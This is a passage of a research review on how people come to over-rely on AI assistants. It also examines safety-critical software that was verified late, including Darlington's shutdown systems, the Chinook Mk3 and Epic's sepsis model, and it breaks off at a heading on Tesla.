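Chatbots are harder to check because people often ask them about subjects they don't know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust their trust to a chatbot's record. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for.

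Over the first four conversations, the assistant established a record of being right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, which covered a question the student had felt unsure about, it always argued against the student's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not.

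| Assistant's record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students relied as much on an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as on one that had been right four times. With feedback, they became more careful, but most still deferred to the assistant that had always been wrong.

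Some students would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

where c is the student's confidence in the original answer, from 0 to 1. A student who is certain never switches by chance, and one with no idea switches half the time. The average was about 40%, so the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded more students than chance would explain.

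### When users are confident and correct

The third experiment, a harder test, randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer.

| | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
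|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The result again depended on feedback. In conversations without it, the assistant with the bad record persuaded slightly more students than the one with the good record, though the difference was not statistically significant.

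The first row also shows that early success can mislead users. After students had confirmed that the assistant was right four times, it persuaded two thirds of them to abandon a correct answer. When students received no feedback, an assistant with the same record persuaded only 38%. Trusting the assistant after four right answers out of four was reasonable, but checking a few answers does not protect users if the system later fails on a different kind of question.

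These results are evidence against the idea that an assistant has to earn trust. Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary at first, but reliance was high from the start and fell only when students saw evidence of errors. In a fourth experiment, students trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Algorithm aversion therefore seems a poor description of how people treat chatbots, at least until they learn of a mistake.

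Users' ratings of an assistant can also differ from how they act on its advice. In the second experiment, students who received no feedback rated the frequency of errors at 4.0 on a 7-point scale for the always-wrong assistant and 3.0 for the always-right one, but they followed both equally often.

The experiments varied the assistant's record but not the order of its good and bad answers, and no group started receiving feedback partway through. They therefore can't show whether feedback works less well once a user has formed a habit of relying on the assistant. Users in the first experiment also had little time to form that habit, because conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average.

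Poorly calibrated trust also makes users' answers less accurate. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with more trust in chatbots gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate answers when it was wrong.

### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right, even though an explanation can in principle help users spot a bad answer. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of studies with users, gives a possible reason: people tend to take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains.

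Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with pre-written answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources.

Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, though by less than explanations did. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The most useful features therefore gave people something to check or exposed a fault.

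These explanations were arguments for an answer rather than accounts of how the model had produced it. Language models offer such arguments by default, probably because developers train them on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about methods such as LIME or about circuits inside a model, but it covers the kind of explanation chatbot users see most often.

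Faults in an explanation can help correct users' trust only if users notice them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning with deliberate errors. People who noticed an error reported much lower trust, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound. Missing steps were especially hard to notice. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, people overlooked it and relied heavily on the answer, compared with 14.5% of the cases with a contradiction.

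According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. Making people think before they accept advice may reduce over-reliance, but it takes more effort.

A team that wins users' trust first and adds explanations later may therefore increase reliance without making it better calibrated. This is an inference, because these studies compared people with and without explanations and did not test whether timing matters. A direct test would have two groups use the same system for a month, one with explanations from the start and the other with explanations added halfway through.

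### Warnings, corrections and apologies

Telling users about a system's weaknesses can have unexpected effects. The 2024 survey cites a study in which people trusted a model more when they were shown its stated accuracy, even if the stated accuracy was poor. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a study in which users looked for faults in an AI system, concluded that showing people the system's weaknesses may lead them to rely on it too little.

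In a third study, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), ordinary users' trust fell as they worked through 15 examples, but telling them about the model's limitations did not by itself explain the drop.

Trust can also depend on who corrects a mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot called Drew gave users false information, which Drew, a web page or another chatbot then corrected. All three corrected the users' beliefs equally well, but Drew kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. This is useful if a chatbot is usually right, but correcting itself could also help a chatbot that is often wrong keep trust it does not deserve.

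The timing of a repair can also matter. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, found that delayed attempts to repair trust in a robot worked better than early ones. Developers who miss the first chance to repair trust may therefore have a better one later.

### How long the effects last

Most of this evidence comes from studies that each lasted one short session. The video study's main task took about 20 minutes, as did the whole insect study. Even Tolmeijer and colleagues' experiment covered less than a week, while a nurse or a driver may use automated assistance for years. Over that time, early impressions could fade, or they could become routines that are hard to change.

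Longer studies give weaker evidence about causes. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey. On one complex problem, confidence in AI-assisted answers rose from 63.6% to 93.8%, but people's ability to solve such problems themselves did not grow to match. This fits the worry that reliance grows faster than the ability to check. But better AI tools could also have raised confidence, and the study had no group that started with a less successful system.

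Users' own accounts suggest that errors affect their trust to very different degrees. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their trust had not changed after they encountered false statements from a language model, while 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of those whose trust did not change may already have expected errors, in which case their trust did not need correcting.

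### What surveys can show

The largest survey of reliance on AI is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% relied on AI output without checking its accuracy and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems.

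The survey's Australian summary, *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025), gives the first item as "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy", and 57% of employees in Australia said they had done this. The wording covers both someone who once accepted a suggested email greeting and someone who never checks a financial report, so the figure does not measure harmful over-reliance.

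The survey also cannot show an order effect, because people answered it only once and their first experience with AI was not controlled. Suppose employees who had a good first experience with AI now check its output less. The good experience may have made them careless, or they may have been less careful from the start and missed the early errors. They may also use better systems, or do work in which mistakes matter less. People who stopped using AI after meeting serious errors early would not appear among its users.

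## Safety-critical software that was verified late

Two well-documented cases of late verification ended differently. At a Canadian nuclear station, engineers verified finished software at great expense, and the station opened. In the UK, the Ministry of Defence bought eight helicopters whose software it could not show to be safe, and it eventually converted them to an older design. Both cases involved conventional software, which is easier to verify than a neural network because people write it and can read it line by line.

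### The Darlington shutdown systems

The Darlington Nuclear Generating Station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Each system monitors conditions such as pressure and flow, and stops the reactor if they reach dangerous levels. Separate computers run the reactor in normal operation.

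These were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to rely on software. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) traced the systems' history in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, drawing on interviews with most of the parties. The station's operator, Ontario Hydro, and the reactors' designer, AECL, expected software to be cheaper than hardware and easier to change. In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told them it had no objection in principle.

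The regulator began examining the software before it was finished. In 1985 its auditors found that the developers were not always following their own plan and had begun coding before the specification was issued. But the requirements were too loosely written for anyone to check the code against them. By March 1987 the regulator's staff were unsure whether the software did what it should, and they warned that it might delay the station's licence.

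The developers had tested the software extensively, but tests could not show that it was safe. Kurt Asmis, writing from the regulator's side in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, contrasts software with a reactor's containment building, which engineers can test at 1.15 times its design pressure and expect to hold at every lower pressure. Software can give the right answer for two nearly identical inputs and the wrong answer for an input between them. The regulator also did not know how software was likely to fail or how to measure its reliability.

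In 1987 the regulator hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who recommended restructuring the software. Experts in four other countries agreed that there might be a serious problem, and Ontario Hydro's internal review found that the software did not meet its original design standards. Ontario Hydro and AECL still refused to restructure it. They argued that the code had a good record, that nobody had found a safety problem, and that rewriting it could introduce new errors.

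By January 1989 it was also too late to make major changes without a long delay to the station. Going back to a hardware system would have taken a year, because the parts were specialised. Parnas therefore proposed a way to inspect the existing code.

### Reconstructing the software's behaviour

The inspection compared two descriptions of the software, one based on its requirements and one on its code. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the steps:

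1. Engineers rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables, using the existing documents and specialists' knowledge of shutdown systems.
2. A team of analysts worked backwards from the code. For each subprogram, they made a table that gave its outputs directly in terms of its inputs and left out all the intermediate calculations.
3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables.
4. Where the tables differed, analysts worked out whether the difference would change what the software did.
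5. The engineers presented the results to the regulator in meetings led by an independent consultant.

For example, suppose part of a shutdown program turns a signal on when the pressure rises above 100 and off when it falls below 95. (This example is invented and much simpler than the real code.) The table made from the code would be:

| Pressure | Shutdown signal after the program runs |
|---|---|
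| Above 100 | On |
| From 95 to 100 | Same as before |
| Below 95 | Off |

If the signal is required to come on at 100 or above, the two tables differ only when the pressure is exactly 100. A tester who tried 94, 97 and 101 would miss the difference. The analysts would find it and then have to decide whether it mattered.

A table of this kind must cover every possible case exactly once. If the conditions in its rows are c₁ to cₙ, then

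$$c_i\wedge c_j=\text{false}\ \text{ for } i\neq j \qquad\qquad c_1\vee c_2\vee\dots\vee c_n=\text{true}$$

The first rule prevents two rows from giving different answers for the same input, and the second prevents gaps. If an engineer left out the middle row above, the table would break the second rule, and reviewers would see that nobody had decided what should happen between 95 and 100.

The method works because each line of a program, and any sequence of lines, defines a mathematical function. Parnas, Asmis and Madey argue in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* that such systematic comparison makes it possible to use software in many safety-critical systems.

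The analysts inspected all the code of both shutdown systems by hand, with little more than spreadsheets to help them. The first system had only about 2,500 executable lines, but its specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders, as did those of the second system. In *Parnas Tables*, a talk about working on the verification, Bill Kelly gives an example in which 34 executable lines needed about 21 pages of tables.

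### What the inspection cost and found

The formal inspection ran from August 1989 to February 1990. It took an estimated 35 person-years, and at one point 25 to 30 people were working on it. Wassyng joined as a contractor for six weeks and stayed for nearly ten months.

Estimates of the cost differ widely:

| | Craigen and colleagues | Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | About $4 million | $18 million to over $30 million |
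| Interest while the station stood idle | $20 million a month | $1.8 million a day |

Craigen and colleagues' figures are in Canadian dollars, and Kelly's presumably are too. Kelly's lower figure for verification appears to be based on 60 people working 60 hours a week for a full year at $100 an hour. The formal inspection took less than a year, though the preparations took time too. Kelly's interest figure is also a rough calculation, based on a station costing $8 billion and an interest rate of 8%.

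On either set of figures, the delay could easily have cost more than the verification. Craigen and colleagues estimate that problems with the shutdown systems delayed the licence by at least two or three months and perhaps as much as a year. At $20 million a month, the delay would have cost between $40 million and $240 million, whereas Ontario Hydro had originally expected to save $1 million by using computers. But Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings had also delayed the station, so the software may not have caused all of the delay.

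The benefits are disputed too. According to Parnas, the inspection found one major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Nancy Leveson, a consultant for Ontario Hydro, suggested a separate analysis that worked backwards from dangerous events to their possible causes. It found no error that could create a hazard but led the developers to make 42 changes.

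Kelly concludes that the money was spent "with no increase in safety". This seems too strong, since Craigen and colleagues report that engineers changed the code in a few cases where safety was at issue. They also describe some of the benefit as greater confidence in software that was already mostly right. Such confidence does not make a reactor safer, but the regulator had no basis for a licence without it.

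In February 1990, the regulator allowed the station to run at full power. In its letter, it called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term". The licence was provisional and allowed no changes to the software, because any change might have required the regulator to repeat the whole inspection. Ontario Hydro also had to redesign the software within a few years.

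### A second version designed for verification

In the 1990s, Ontario Hydro and AECL built new software for the same task. They first agreed with the regulator on a development process. Engineers then wrote the requirements and the design as tables that nuclear engineers could read.

This let them divide the verification into two smaller steps. They checked the design against the requirements, and then the code against the design. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, express the overall goal of the first step as

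$$REQ = OUT\circ SOF\circ IN$$

REQ is the required relationship between reactor conditions and the shutdown system's actions. IN describes how the input devices turn physical conditions into numbers, SOF what the software does with those numbers, and OUT how the output devices turn the results into actions. The small circles mean that each function works on the result of the one to its right.

In an example from Lawford and Wassyng, a sensor produces 3.4 volts at a temperature of 500.3 kelvin. Another device converts this voltage into the number 2785, and a software module converts 2785 into a temperature of 500 kelvin for the rest of the program to use. If engineers replaced the sensor, they should have to change only that module. Programmers call this way of isolating details information hiding, and Parnas had recommended it for the first version.

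Other design rules also made verification easier:

- The developers listed the changes they thought likely and confined each one to a single module.
- They defined constants as ranges and verified the software for the whole range, so that a later adjustment within it needed no new proof.
- Each subprogram read all its inputs before calculating anything. Otherwise a value such as a timer might change halfway through, which could make a proof impossible.

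The design had more than 200 blocks. Engineers verified about 70% of them with an automatic theorem prover and the rest, which involved matters such as timing, with careful arguments by hand. If a document changed, the computer could rerun all the automatic proofs overnight. Engineers still repeated all the automatic work by hand, because a regulator gives little credit to a tool whose own errors could go unnoticed.

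This time the regulator waited until the work was complete and then inspected only one part of the software, in detail. Since the developers could not predict which part it would choose, they had to prepare all the software to the same standard.

### Whether timing explains the difference

Darlington is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on late verification, because the same organisations built software for the same task twice:

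| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | English and informal code, turned into tables after programming | Tables from the start |
| Verification | One large step from the code back to the requirements | Two smaller steps during development |
| Regulator's inspection | All the code | A sample |
| Later changes | None allowed | Planned for in the design |

But timing was not the only difference. The organisations behind the second version had just spent months working out exactly what the first one did. They also had better methods, because the first inspection had forced them to invent many of their own. The regulator had learned what evidence to ask for and had agreed to the process in advance.

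Some of these advantages would have been missing even if verification had come first in the 1980s. Craigen and colleagues thought that most of the verification cost came from doing proofs by hand and learning a new technique. A team that had started verifying in 1983 would also have had to learn the technique, but perhaps without a power station sitting idle until the results were ready.

Lawford and Wassyng blame the lateness, arguing that no formal method would have done better on software developed without verification in mind. This is plausible, because rules such as reading all the inputs first have to be built into the code. However, both worked on the redesign. They do not say what the second version cost, and neither do Wassyng and colleagues, who call its method much more effective. The comparison is therefore good evidence that early design choices make verification easier, but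 it can't show how much money an early start would have saved.

### The Chinook Mk3 helicopters

In 1995 the UK Ministry of Defence ordered 14 Chinook helicopters from Boeing and decided that eight should be the Mk3, an enhanced version for special forces. The eight were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998. *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a review by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, explains what went wrong.

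The new displays did not fit the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the UK ministry could not afford it and chose a mix of old instruments and new digital systems. The contract did not require anyone to analyse the cockpit software against UK defence standards. Officials thought they could argue that the software was safe because it was similar to the Dutch equipment. But the mixed cockpit was unique, so evidence about the Dutch helicopters was not enough.

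Boeing had delivered all eight helicopters by December 2001, as the contract required. The ministry could not show that the helicopters' flight instruments met its standards, so it allowed them to fly only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where pilots could navigate by sight. These restrictions made them useful only for limited trials, and the ministry put them in storage.

The ministry could have tried to verify the software late, as Ontario Hydro had done. One of the main contractors offered access to some of the software data. But the National Audit Office warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might not succeed, because the existing software was not suited to the techniques for checking its design. The inspectors at Darlington, by contrast, had all the source code and the help of the organisations that wrote it. Edward Leigh, chairman of the Public Accounts Committee,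 said at the launch of the UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) that the failure to secure access to the source code had "hamstrung" the programme from the start.

In June 2004, after analysing twelve options, the ministry chose a project called Fix to Field, which was meant to make the helicopters airworthy and fit for special operations. Negotiations over its price dragged on. In March 2007, when British forces in Afghanistan urgently needed more helicopters, the ministry cancelled the project and decided to convert the Mk3s to roughly the older Mk2 standard. According to the National Audit Office, the conversion would make them available two years sooner, but with fewer capabilities. The office put the total cost, including the original purchase, at about £422 million.

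### Why one case is foreclosure and the other mostly delay

The Chinook case fits the definition of foreclosure because an early decision made a later property too costly to achieve. The ministry ordered eight helicopters with a new cockpit for special operations but ended up with eight of an older kind. At Darlington, the original software went into service, and the version that replaced it did the same job with better evidence behind it. The lasting losses were mainly money and time, though for several years nobody was allowed to change the first version.

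However, late verification was only one reason the Mk3 cockpit stayed out of service. FlightGlobal reported in 2008 that the National Audit Office had found that the abandoned Fix to Field repair plan would have cost £85 million more than conversion but was "well planned, technically mature, and affordable". The auditors also concluded that the conversion would have been unnecessary if the ministry had moved faster. The original contract slowed the repair, and the war in Afghanistan left too little time to finish it.

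The armed forces may also have lost less than these eight aircraft alone would suggest. The ministry expected to have a better system for flying in very low light on another Chinook by the end of 2011, according to its reply to Parliament in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009). Fix to Field would have taken about as long. Even with verified software, the Mk3 would not have met all the ministry's requirements, because the contract delivered only 55 of 100 elements that the ministry had called essential.

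The other six helicopters from the same order kept the older cockpit and flew satisfactorily from the time Boeing delivered them, so a general fault in the aircraft is an unlikely explanation. This comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the eight Mk3s had different cockpits as well as missing evidence. Isolating it would require two orders for the same mixed cockpit, one with a contract that required the analysis and one without.

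The ministry later told Parliament that it would no longer sign such contracts until it had arranged access to essential source code or found another acceptable way to assure safety. This keeps late verification possible without requiring all verification to come first. A hospital buying an AI warning system could similarly secure the right to test the model, examine its training records and receive notice of updates.

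### Do late repairs cost more?

The cost of late work does not always rise as steeply as it did in these two cases. If it did, developers would nearly always do best to verify first. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), the best-known case for a steep rise, Barry Boehm used data from large projects at companies such as IBM and TRW to estimate that an error could cost about 100 times as much to fix after delivery as at the requirements stage. In 2001 he and Victor Basili put the ratio at about five to one for small, non-critical systems.

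In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Tim Menzies and colleagues tested the idea on newer records, from 171 software projects carried out between 2006 and 2014. They compared the effort needed to resolve problems soon after they arose with the effort needed later. Problems resolved later did not consistently or substantially take more effort. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may be a historical relic that appears only in certain kinds of project.

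This disagreement affects whether to adopt or verify first. In the earlier hospital example, verifying first was better if late repair cost more than nine times as much as early repair. Boehm's figure for large systems is far above that threshold, but his later figure for small systems and the results from the 171 projects are below it.

Both findings could be right. The newer projects used the Team Software Process, in which engineers measure and review their own work at every stage. Late problems may be easy to fix when a team has good records and well-organised code. Programming tools have also improved since the 1970s, when many of Boehm's projects took place.

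Boehm and Menzies studied the cost of fixing known errors, which was not the main expense at Darlington. The analysts there spent most of their time finding out what the software did and showing that it matched the requirements, and they would have had to do this even if the code had contained no errors. Similarly, the Chinook software may have worked perfectly, but the ministry had no way to show that it did.

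A development team can therefore find that late repairs take little work but late assurance takes a lot. At Darlington, for example, a programmer might have corrected a wrong pressure limit in a minute, but engineers might then have had to redo months of proofs. The Menzies result is therefore much less reassuring for a team that will have to convince a regulator than for one that expects to fix a few faults after launch.

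### Late verification that worked

The UK also analysed the software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, after suppliers had developed the software to civil aviation standards. The analysts used static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. They found many anomalies, but only about 1% had implications for safety, according to Andy German's *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003).

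The number of anomalies depended heavily on the programming language. Software in SPARK, a restricted language designed for verification, had about one anomaly for every 250 lines, and software in C had many more. At the SPARK rate, a 25,000-line program would have about 100 anomalies. Perhaps one of them would affect safety, and analysts would have to examine them all to find it.

These figures support a middle position between verifying everything first and leaving all verification until the end. A team that chooses a suitable language early can do much of the verification later at a reasonable cost. But different suppliers wrote the programs, so better engineers or easier tasks may explain some of SPARK's advantage.

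SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones, is a more clearly successful case. Richard Hipp released it in 2000 and added its most demanding tests years later, after it was already in wide use. These tests meet a standard known as modified condition/decision coverage, which aviation authorities expect for the most critical software. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the temperature is high and the sensor is working. Testers must show that each of these two conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least three tests:

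| Temperature high? | Sensor working? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | On |
| No | Yes | Off |
| Yes | No | Off |

In a 2021 interview with the podcast *CoRecursive*, Hipp said that reaching full coverage took about a year of 60-hour weeks and that very few bugs appeared for years afterwards. This is one developer's recollection, but it is strong evidence that late assurance doesn't always lead to foreclosure. Hipp had important advantages over the Ministry of Defence. He had written the code, he could change any part of it, and people could keep using SQLite while he worked.

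### Which projects attract an inquiry

The best-documented cases of late verification are probably worse than the typical case, because auditors and parliamentary committees investigate projects that go wrong, while few people write about a late check that finds few problems. The National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee each published two reports on the eight Mk3 helicopters. The committee called their purchase one of the worst it had ever seen, but acknowledged that failures on this scale were not representative of defence purchasing.

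A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 projects verify their software late and 5 of them go badly. If investigators write about all 5 failures and only 1 of the 95 successes, a reader will find that 83% of the published cases (5 of 6) went badly, when only 5% of all the projects did.

Selection can also hide the drawbacks of verifying early. If a company spends a year verifying a product that nobody then buys, the wasted work is unlikely to lead to a public inquiry. Some late verification may seem to have gone well only because a fault it missed has not yet caused an accident.

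Craigen and colleagues chose Darlington as one of 12 cases in their survey of industrial uses of formal methods. The regulator helped to pay for the survey, and several later accounts come from people who worked on the software. These sources agree closely on what was done but disagree about whether it was worth the money. There is no neutral audit like the one for the Chinook.

### Starting from the system around the AI

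In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield, who took part in the Darlington interviews for the 1993 survey, and John Rushby apply lessons from safety-critical engineering to AI. They argue that engineers must understand a critical component almost completely before relying on it, and that this is not feasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend that developers start with the whole system and design it so that safety depends as little as possible on the AI component, for example by surrounding the AI with simpler components that can block a dangerous action.

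Darlington's shutdown systems are guards of this kind. Their only task is to stop the reactor if something goes wrong, whatever the main control system is doing. Asmis notes that the regulator never put the more complicated control system through the formal inspection, because the techniques were too demanding to apply to it. Keeping the shutdown systems separate allowed the most expensive verification to be concentrated on a few thousand lines of code.

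This approach changes what developers have to verify first. A hospital might use an AI model to recommend drug doses and add a short conventional program that blocks any dose above a limit set by pharmacists. The developers could verify the short program completely before launch and keep studying the model afterwards. They could also replace the model without verifying the program again, as long as the limit still applied.

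A guard protects only against failures it can detect. The dose limit would not help a patient whose illness the model had missed, because no simple rule can detect the illness. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same difficulty with self-driving cars. A guard can easily calculate whether a car has room to stop, but it needs the positions of the other vehicles, and finding those usually requires machine learning too. They suggest using several different methods of perception and restricting the conditions in which each one has to work, which reduces but does not eliminate the trust placed in any single model.

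## Machine-learning systems in hospitals and on roads: use before verification

Hospitals and drivers have relied on machine-learning systems before anyone outside the developer had checked them thoroughly. Some of these systems improved a great deal afterwards. Fixes spread slowly when the developer did not control the copies in use, and in one case hospitals depended on a system so heavily that they could not properly test its replacement.

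### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Many US hospitals keep their patient records in software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic added the Epic Sepsis Model, which repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff when the score was high. The model calculated this score by combining items of patient data, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although Epic kept the model's details private.

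Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Epic model scored 0.63, much lower than the company had reported.

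The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis differently. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis at some point during a stay, but an alert is useful only if it comes before staff have noticed the illness. The model also counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, but physicians who order them often suspect an infection already.

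*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the Epic sepsis model's area under the curve in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In a comparison of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work well at another.

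### A better model that many hospitals do not use

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Each hospital can adjust it using records of its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version did better on every measure at every site. The table gives the range across the four systems, with each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

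| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

False alarms remain common. Of every 1,000 patients in the Michigan analysis, about 41 had sepsis. The new model would correctly flag about 25 of them and wrongly flag about 160 other patients. Across the four systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

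The Michigan figures also leave out some of the hardest cases. The new model's scores are unreliable in the first hour of care until a blood count is ready. The researchers therefore excluded the 30% of sepsis patients who met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count. If those patients counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of all cases instead of 60%.

Hospitals still need to check the model locally. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more cases.

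By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. This was almost three years after Epic released the replacement and four years after the Michigan study. Wong and colleagues do not explain why these organisations had not switched. Switching takes some work, since a hospital has to adjust the model to its own patients, choose a new threshold and find out how many alerts to expect.

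For hospitals that switched, the late verification may only have delayed the move to a better model. The others still use the worse one, but nobody knows how many of them would have chosen a better system if they had seen an outside test in 2018.

### Hospitals that could not switch the alerts off

The best way to compare two versions of a warning system is to run both in the background, without showing their scores to staff. Wong and colleagues could not do this because the four health systems depended on the alerts to care for patients. The new version had to run live, with only the old one in the background.

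Live alerts can change the records that researchers use to judge them. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if they had signs of organ failure and staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could lead a physician to order both for a borderline patient who would otherwise have received neither. The patient may then count as a sepsis case, and the alert as a correct prediction.

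Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think this effect was small. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one. These are good reasons, but a silent test would have removed the problem. Early reliance on the first version therefore weakened the evidence about the second, but it did not prevent Epic from building a better model.

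Early use also produced less useful data than one might expect. The Michigan team found the missed cases by comparing scores with patient records, which a hospital can do without sending any alerts. Only live use can show how staff respond to alerts and whether more patients survive, but the 2026 study was not designed to measure survival.

Duke's Sepsis Watch, which its developers validated at the hospital before launch, has generally had a higher published area under the curve than the second version of Epic's sepsis model. This does not show that validating first produced a better model, because Duke built its system for its own patients, while Epic had to supply hospitals across the country.

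### Recalls of AI medical devices

Larger samples can show whether products with less evidence behind them have problems more often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI medical devices through the 510(k) route, which does not require companies to run a new patient trial.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused 44.

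Companies began 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). But about 97% of the devices went a year without a recall, and 92% went five years.

The study found that devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation were more likely to have a recall, with an odds ratio of 2.8 after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. If 3% of devices with reported validation had a recall, for example, that ratio would imply a recall rate of about 8% for devices without it.

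Several things weaken the link between late verification and recalls:

- A company may have validated a device without the public summary mentioning it.
- A company can fix faulty software with an ordinary update, which the study did not count unless the company labelled it a recall.
- Many of the devices were new, so only their early recalls could appear in the data. This could make recalls look more concentrated in the first year than they really are.
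- Companies with shares on the stock market made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They may rush products to market, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or they may sell more units and so discover more faults.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. However, in a later analysis of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren and Caiani (2026) also found more recalls among those with missing information about clinical studies. The samples probably overlap heavily, so this is more a check on the method than independent evidence.

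Neither study compared the same device with and without early validation, and a company that runs a clinical study before selling its product may also have better engineers or a simpler product. Testing before sale does not remove the need to test afterward. Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 review which found that AI programs with strong results before sale often did worse in ordinary hospitals.

### Tesla's late checks on driver attention

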